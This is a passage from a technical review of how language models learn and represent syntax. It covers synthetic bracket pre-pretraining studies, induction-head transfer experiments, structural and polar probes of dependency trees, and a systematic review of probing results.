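Adding far more mathematics to the text did not reduce the gain from training on brackets, so the nested structure of mathematics apparently doesn't replace what a network learns from them. Removing web text, which left only code and mathematics, reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2.

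Grammar scores improved less often than the other scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its average over the second half of training is larger than its standard deviation between checkpoints. By this standard, training on brackets improved the benchmark average in 10 of the 12 combinations, retrieval in 7 and BLiMP, the grammar test, in only 1, where the benchmark average fell. The longer runs improved BLiMP at only 4 of the 14 points.

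Tests of the other first phases at 3 billion parameters distinguished useful data from formal grammar. The table shows the average change across the four collections.

| First phase | Benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| MP-STRUCT Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

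Training on cellular automata, which have no grammar, helped about as much as training on brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that in a useful first phase of training, a network learns to retrieve information from a specific earlier position. They point out that the largest gains came on benchmarks where the answer depends on the preceding passage.

### Grammar or retrieval?

The two larger studies may disagree partly because their designs differ. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 30 times as many bracket tokens as Hu and colleagues, batches 32 times as large, and at least 12 times as much text. A small advantage in grammar after a billion tokens could disappear after 20 billion, when any model has seen plenty of English syntax. BLiMP is also noisy. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, the effect at the last checkpoint differed from the six-checkpoint average by a mean of 1.5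 points, about twice the gain that Hu and colleagues reported. BLiMP could therefore miss a small lasting improvement in grammar, but the results do show that the benchmark gains do not depend on a large one.

The evidence for retrieval is also incomplete. The score on repeated lists is the loss over the whole passage, including the introduction and the first copy of the list, which don't require retrieving the list. Any general improvement in prediction would therefore lower the score, even if retrieval did not improve.

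The tasks also don't divide as neatly as the explanation requires. In the crossing brackets that both groups used, the next token opens a new pair half of the time and otherwise closes one of the open types, chosen at random. After "( {", the tokens ")" and "}" therefore have a probability of 0.25 each, whichever bracket came first and however far back it was. In nested brackets with the same probability of closing, "}" would have a probability of 0.5. A network can predict the probabilities for crossing brackets exactly by counting the open brackets of each type, without locating any bracket's partner. But the Set task seems to require the network to find its place in the earlier list, because the distinct items have to appear in their original order.

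Set may also have failed because the models had to predict the input list as well as the output. Yamaguchi and colleagues define their loss over the whole sequence, whereas *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), the source of the task, computes it only on the output for tasks with an input and an output. If the input list was random, learning to predict it may have done harm, as training on random integers did in the experiments of Hu and colleagues.

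Copying is another problem for the retrieval explanation. It requires the model to retrieve a specific earlier token at every step of the second half of the string. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, training on copying improved the score on repeated lists but did not reduce the loss on ordinary text.

Because of the cost, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated only one comparison, the 3-billion-parameter model with and without brackets on one collection. Across three random starts, the benchmark gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, and the loss on repeated lists changed by −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040. The consistent gains make the benchmark result more convincing, but the second model gained as much as the others with no improvement in retrieval, which weakens the case that better retrieval explains the gain.

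The evidence from attention heads fits either explanation. Hu and colleagues showed that heads selected for brackets matter for text, but a head that looks up earlier tokens would give the same result even if it had no role in building phrases.

### Extra training and starting weights

Training on brackets could also help simply because the network's original random weights were a poor starting point. Stern and colleagues reproduced a published gain of about 5% in perplexity from training on cellular automata, then started the token embeddings from smaller random numbers. Both networks improved, but the one trained only on text improved more, which eliminated the gain from cellular automata. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the initial weights.

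Stern and colleagues also tuned the initial weights separately for each method and added brackets or cellular automata on top of a fixed amount of text. Both kinds of synthetic data helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion. When training on synthetic data first instead used up part of a fixed computing budget, it never reduced the loss on text. One of these tests trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them repeatedly worked better than adding synthetic data.

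In Yamaguchi and colleagues' control phase, the same amount of extra text helped less than brackets, which seems to contradict this. But they restarted the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule after that phase, and Stern and colleagues found that restarting the optimiser makes such a control worse. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested nested and crossing brackets with English and five other European languages. Stern and colleagues report that the study confirmed the original gain but did not find it consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

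The networks' performance on the synthetic data also dropped once they began learning text. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented the drop but did not significantly improve their performance on text. The drop makes findings less likely to transfer, because a network that can no longer predict brackets may have lost or altered the mechanism it used to predict them.

### A mechanism that survives

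Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, followed a specific mechanism through two phases of training. In the first, they trained networks with 127 million parameters on English, German, Turkish, crossing brackets, or English with every word replaced by its part of speech. For the second, they replaced the embeddings and output layer with random ones and trained the networks on different English text.

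After 10 million words of the second phase, the networks that had started on English had up to 45% lower perplexity than those without a first phase. Starting on parts of speech lowered perplexity by 20%, and starting on crossing brackets lowered it by 11%. The larger advantages depended on induction heads, which complete repeated sequences, and on earlier heads that give each position information about the previous token. These heads stayed in nearly the same places when the researchers repeated the second phase with different random seeds.

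Fittschen and colleagues copied the first layer and six induction-related heads from a network trained on English into an otherwise random network. After 30 million words, this recovered 79% of the full advantage. Copying the first layer with six random heads recovered 37%. Resetting the first layer and the six induction-related heads in the original network left 6%. A version of the circuit built by hand, without trained weights, worked as well as the complete trained network.

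This is the kind of evidence needed to transfer findings to natural language, but the circuit copies repeated sequences and does not parse. Training on crossing brackets did not produce it. Networks that started on these brackets formed induction heads no earlier than networks without a first phase, and in different places each time. They still kept an advantage of about 5% up to 100 million words, and by 300 million words, starting on brackets helped more than starting on English. This smaller, longer-lasting benefit must come from something other than induction heads.

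## Looking for the same structures in pretrained language models

Most research on syntax inside language models looks for the syntax trees linguists use in the activations of networks pretrained on natural text. These experiments rarely try to repeat the measurements made on cfg3, so each finding from grammar-trained transformers has at best a near equivalent in this research. The evidence is strongest that syntactic structure can be decoded from the activations.

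### Dependency trees as distances and directions

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced the best-known method. It looks for dependency trees. In "The cat chases the mouse", both nouns depend on "chases" and each "the" depends on its noun. "Cat" and "mouse" are therefore two links apart, and the two articles are four apart. The probe is a matrix B, trained so that

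‖B(h(u) − h(v))‖² ≈ the number of links between words u and v

where h(u) and h(v) are the activation vectors of the two words. To obtain a tree, researchers connect all the words with the lines that have the smallest total length. Hewitt and Manning found such a matrix for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model that was not a transformer, but not for their baselines.

The usual score is the percentage of the linguists' links that the reconstructed tree contains. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) reports 65.5% for a multilingual version of BERT on the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated blogs, emails, reviews and similar texts.

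A structural probe ignores the type and direction of a link, so it cannot distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) added this information with a polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. They trained a single matrix so that the difference between the vectors of two linked words points the same way for every link of the same type, such as subject links, and at right angles to the differences for other types, such as object links.

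On new sentences from the English Web Treebank, the polar probe found the correct link, type and direction for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. It did much better when it was given the links and only had to tell their types apart. Two links of the same type had more similar directions than two of different types 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the raw activations and 50%, or chance, for a polar probe on an untrained model. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the raw activations do well because words of the same class have similar vectors, and the classes of two linked words already indicate much about their relation.

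The probe was also tested on 100 sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". The words of the main clause had nearly the same positions in the probe's space as in "The book fascinates my teacher". The code for subjects and objects therefore seems not to depend on what comes between them, at least in this kind of sentence.

### Which links are hard to recover

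An average over all links hides large differences. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored structural probes separately for each of about forty relations in *Wall Street Journal* text. They tested five models, from BERT to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance between linked words, then levelled off.

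Links between a passive verb and its auxiliary were among the easiest to recover. The hardest included links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency does not explain the difference, because the two kinds of link are about equally common in the corpus.

This resembles the result on cfg3f, where probes of left-to-right networks also did worse at the upper levels of the tree than at the lower ones. But links between clauses also tend to be long, and they can involve almost any verb. Vigneaux and colleagues found that a relation is harder to recover when the words that head it have more diverse vectors, largely regardless of distance. A grammar with three tokens and three symbols per level has very little such diversity, so part of the difficulty in English may come from its vocabulary rather than the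 height of its trees.

Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences whose words had been shuffled. None of the patterns appeared, so they do not come only from which words tend to occur together.

### Why the scores are not comparable

Scores of 60% to 70% are not directly comparable to the 86% to 100% that probes of the original GPT reached on cfg3f, because the tasks are very different. A cfg3 probe only has to choose among three symbols at each level. In a 20-word sentence, a structural probe has to find 19 links among 190 pairs of words. Predicting the types and directions of the links as well is harder still. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) calculate in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that five words have 125 possible trees without types and directions, and just over a billion with them.

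The probes also differ in form. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe could combine vectors from the whole string, whereas a structural probe compares two words at a time. A probe's form affects its score. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024) reports 66.7% for a linear probe on BERT's last layer and 69.7% for a nonlinear one.

The correct tree is also less certain in English than in cfg3, where it is the tree that generated the string. English trees are linguists' descriptions, and a model could group words in some other useful way. *Perturbed Masking* (2020), which extracted trees from BERT without training a probe, concludes that BERT learned "its own syntax" and did not copy a human design. Consistent with this, *75 Languages, 1 Model* found that fine-tuning multilingual BERT on the treebank raised the structural probe's score from 65.5% to 79.7%. A probe of this form can therefore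 recover about 80% of the links if the activations follow the linguists' conventions closely enough. The lower score before fine-tuning could mean that the model lacked some of the structure or that it represented the structure differently.

These differences all tend to lower English scores, but word meaning can raise them, because a probe can link "cat" to "chases" without any information about the sentence's structure.

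### Nonsense words

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured how much probes rely on such guesses. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank with made-up words, wherever they had one with a suitable ending. Function words such as "the" and "of" stayed, so the correct trees did not change. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

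The score of one probe, trained to produce the correct tree directly, fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models. For BERT, its score was still 20.4 points above the best score from word vectors without context.

The other was a structural probe, scored by how well its predicted distances correlated with the true ones. The baseline for BERT and RoBERTa ignores the words and guesses the most typical tree for the sentence's length.

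| | Lead over the baseline, ordinary sentences | Lead over the baseline, nonsense sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 scored 0.580 on the nonsense sentences, slightly less than the 0.584 achieved by simply linking each word to its neighbour.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about the models from these drops, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences learns to use whatever clues those sentences offer. A probe trained on nonsense might find more syntax in the same activations. Some of the drop could also reflect the models' difficulty with unfamiliar words rather than a lack of syntax. BERT had similar trouble with random vectors in Anand and colleagues' tests, although the made-up words, unlike those vectors, had English endings.

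### Grammaticality and plausibility

Another way to separate syntax from meaning is to look for a signal that depends on only one of them. The probability a language model gives a sentence depends on both. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table" 146 trillion times the probability of a long, unusual but grammatical sentence about a rusty key. Wang, Qiu and colleagues asked whether the activations contain a signal more specific to syntax in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026).

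One study took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. It trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies, using only the activations at the last token, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On the sentence pairs in BLiMP, the probe scored the correct sentence higher 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The models' own probabilities, adjusted for length, were higher for the correct sentence 75% to 80% of the time.

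On pairs that differed only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", the probe instead did worse than the probabilities. Its scores correlated only weakly or moderately with the probabilities. A probe trained only on English did better than the probabilities on most tests in six other languages.

This is good evidence that the models represent something close to grammaticality, separately from how likely a sentence is, but weaker evidence that they represent a parse tree. The probe gives one number for a whole sentence, and a model could detect many errors from a few neighbouring words. For ellipsis and for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", the probe was less accurate than the probabilities in all six models.

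### Where models store phrases

The last token in these experiments was usually a punctuation mark. A sentence is the largest phrase in its own tree, so the result is an example of information about a phrase appearing at the phrase's end. But all six models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence. Wang and colleagues did not compare the last token with other positions.

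For smaller phrases, the closest match is the feature that Hanna and Mueller found at the ends of subordinate clauses, though only in a very small model and for a few types of sentence.

Dependency probes use the activations at a phrase's head, which is not always its last word. In the sentence about the book, the subject phrase ends at "reads", but the polar probe tests for a link between "book" and "fascinates". A left-to-right model computes the activations at "book" before it reaches the rest of the phrase, so much of the evidence for the link must be in the activations at "fascinates". The probe doesn't test whether "reads" also carries a summary of the phrase. Researchers could test this by probing for the phrase type at the head, the last word and the token after the phrase, using phrases whose head comes early.

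Wang and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Eisape and others as evidence that language models represent incremental parse states, which are partial analyses of the sentence up to the current word. This evidence fits a parser that updates unfinished phrases at every word at least as well as it fits one that waits for each phrase to end. It does not establish that the models use dynamic programming. The dependency probes don't establish this either, because they test only for the correct tree, as the cfg3 probes do.

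Some attention heads in language models also follow syntax, but the known pattern differs from boundary attention. Vigneaux and colleagues note that in most of the syntactic heads Clark and others identified in BERT in 2019, a word attends to the word it depends on, regardless of where phrases end. There is some causal evidence that models use syntactic information. *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 2B in which shifting the activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones changed the grammatical number of the predicted verb. But the review also cites a 2025 study by Agarwal and others in which probing results did not explain how well models did on tests of grammar.

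### Layer order

In grammar-trained networks, small phrases become readable in earlier layers than large ones. Two 2019 studies of BERT, one by Tenney and others and one by Jawahar and others, described a similar progression from local information to more abstract structure. Later results broadly agree. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* found that the trees recovered from BERT's third layer mostly connect words to their neighbours. According to Vigneaux and colleagues, a 2025 study by Someya and others found that BERT builds syntactic trees from the bottom up.

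Syntax is usually easiest to decode from layers near the middle of a network. Graichen and colleagues found that this was the most common result among 56 studies that reported where syntax was easiest to decode. The table gives the best layer for the polar probe and for the grammaticality probe.

| Model | Probe | Best layer | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Polar | 16 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Polar | 16 | 32 |
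| Mistral-7B | Polar | 16 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Grammaticality | 10 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grammaticality | 11 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Grammaticality | 8 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Grammaticality | 18 | 42 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Grammaticality | 14 | 32 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Grammaticality | 15 | 32 |

The best layer for syntax lies between about a third and two thirds of the way through the model. Graichen and colleagues stress that studies usually find syntax stronger in the middle layers but still present in the others, and that the stages overlap.

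The role of the later layers is a separate question. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They treated each model as a set of connections that carry vectors from one point in the network to another. Starting at the output, they repeatedly added the connection that made the largest relative contribution to the point it fed into. They then set the other connections to zero and compared the resulting prediction with the full model's.

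About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer that reads 100 tokens, this is about 5,000 connections out of 5 million. Most of the connections needed were in the earlier layers. With 1% of the connections, the reduced model recovered 40% to 60% of the probability in the full prediction. Connections added after that came increasingly from later layers and from attention, and each changed the prediction only slightly.

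Parley likens Kervadec and colleagues' results to networks trained on varying trees, where the second half of the layers gradually improves the prediction. The comparison is loose because Kervadec and colleagues measured how much computation a prediction needs, not whether any of it is syntactic. Common words needed less computation than rare ones, which suggests that the small early core captures simple statistics such as word frequency. In Parley's networks, by contrast, the first half of the layers builds the tree. A model that guessed a common word early and corrected the guess later would match Kervadec and colleagues' results without parsing.

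### Learning order

Graichen and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Chang and Bergen for the finding that language models acquire rich syntactic representations early in pretraining. That finding is about syntax as a whole, and does not show whether models learn short phrases before long ones, as they do on cfg3.

The learning curves that Cagnetta and colleagues measured on natural text suggest that models learn short-range correlations between tokens before long-range ones, but these correlations need not come from a tree.

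Repeating Vigneaux and colleagues' breakdown on copies of a model saved at different points in training would be a closer match. If the model learns leaves first, the links within short phrases should become readable first and those between clauses last, even when the relations are equally frequent. Many studies of internal mechanisms follow models through training, according to Graichen and colleagues, but most examine only the finished model.

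### Encoders and decoders

The encoder disadvantage, the weakness of masked models near the top of cfg3 trees, does not appear in the natural-text results. BERT-large is a masked model and far smaller than Llama-2-7B, yet the polar probe scored seven points higher on it. In Graichen and colleagues' analysis of BLiMP scores, masked models did about nine points better than left-to-right ones, after adjusting for the amount of training data. In about 1,500 results from other tests, covering 113 languages, the type of model made no significant difference.

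These comparisons are not a fair test of the cfg3 finding. A masked model uses the words on both sides of each position, which helps a probe applied to individual words. English sentences are also much shorter than cfg3 strings, so nearby tokens can give a masked model most of the sentence. And among models with more than a billion parameters, Graichen and colleagues found BLiMP scores only for left-to-right ones.

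### The balance of the evidence

Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, and the rest had mixed or negative results. Of the 140 studies of internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Many of the mixed and critical findings suggest that models rely on surface patterns rather than abstract rules.

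The reviewers note that these percentages may be too high because researchers are more likely to publish positive results. The studies are also narrow. English was the only language in 69% of the articles, and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants. Only 19% of the studies used methods that intervene in the model.

Models were more accurate than average on tests of word classes and agreement, and less accurate on tests of hierarchical structure, such as recursion, centre-embedding and ambiguous attachment. Probing studies, by contrast, reported success about equally often for every kind of syntax. Graichen and colleagues conclude that a successful probe does not, by itself, reliably show how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.
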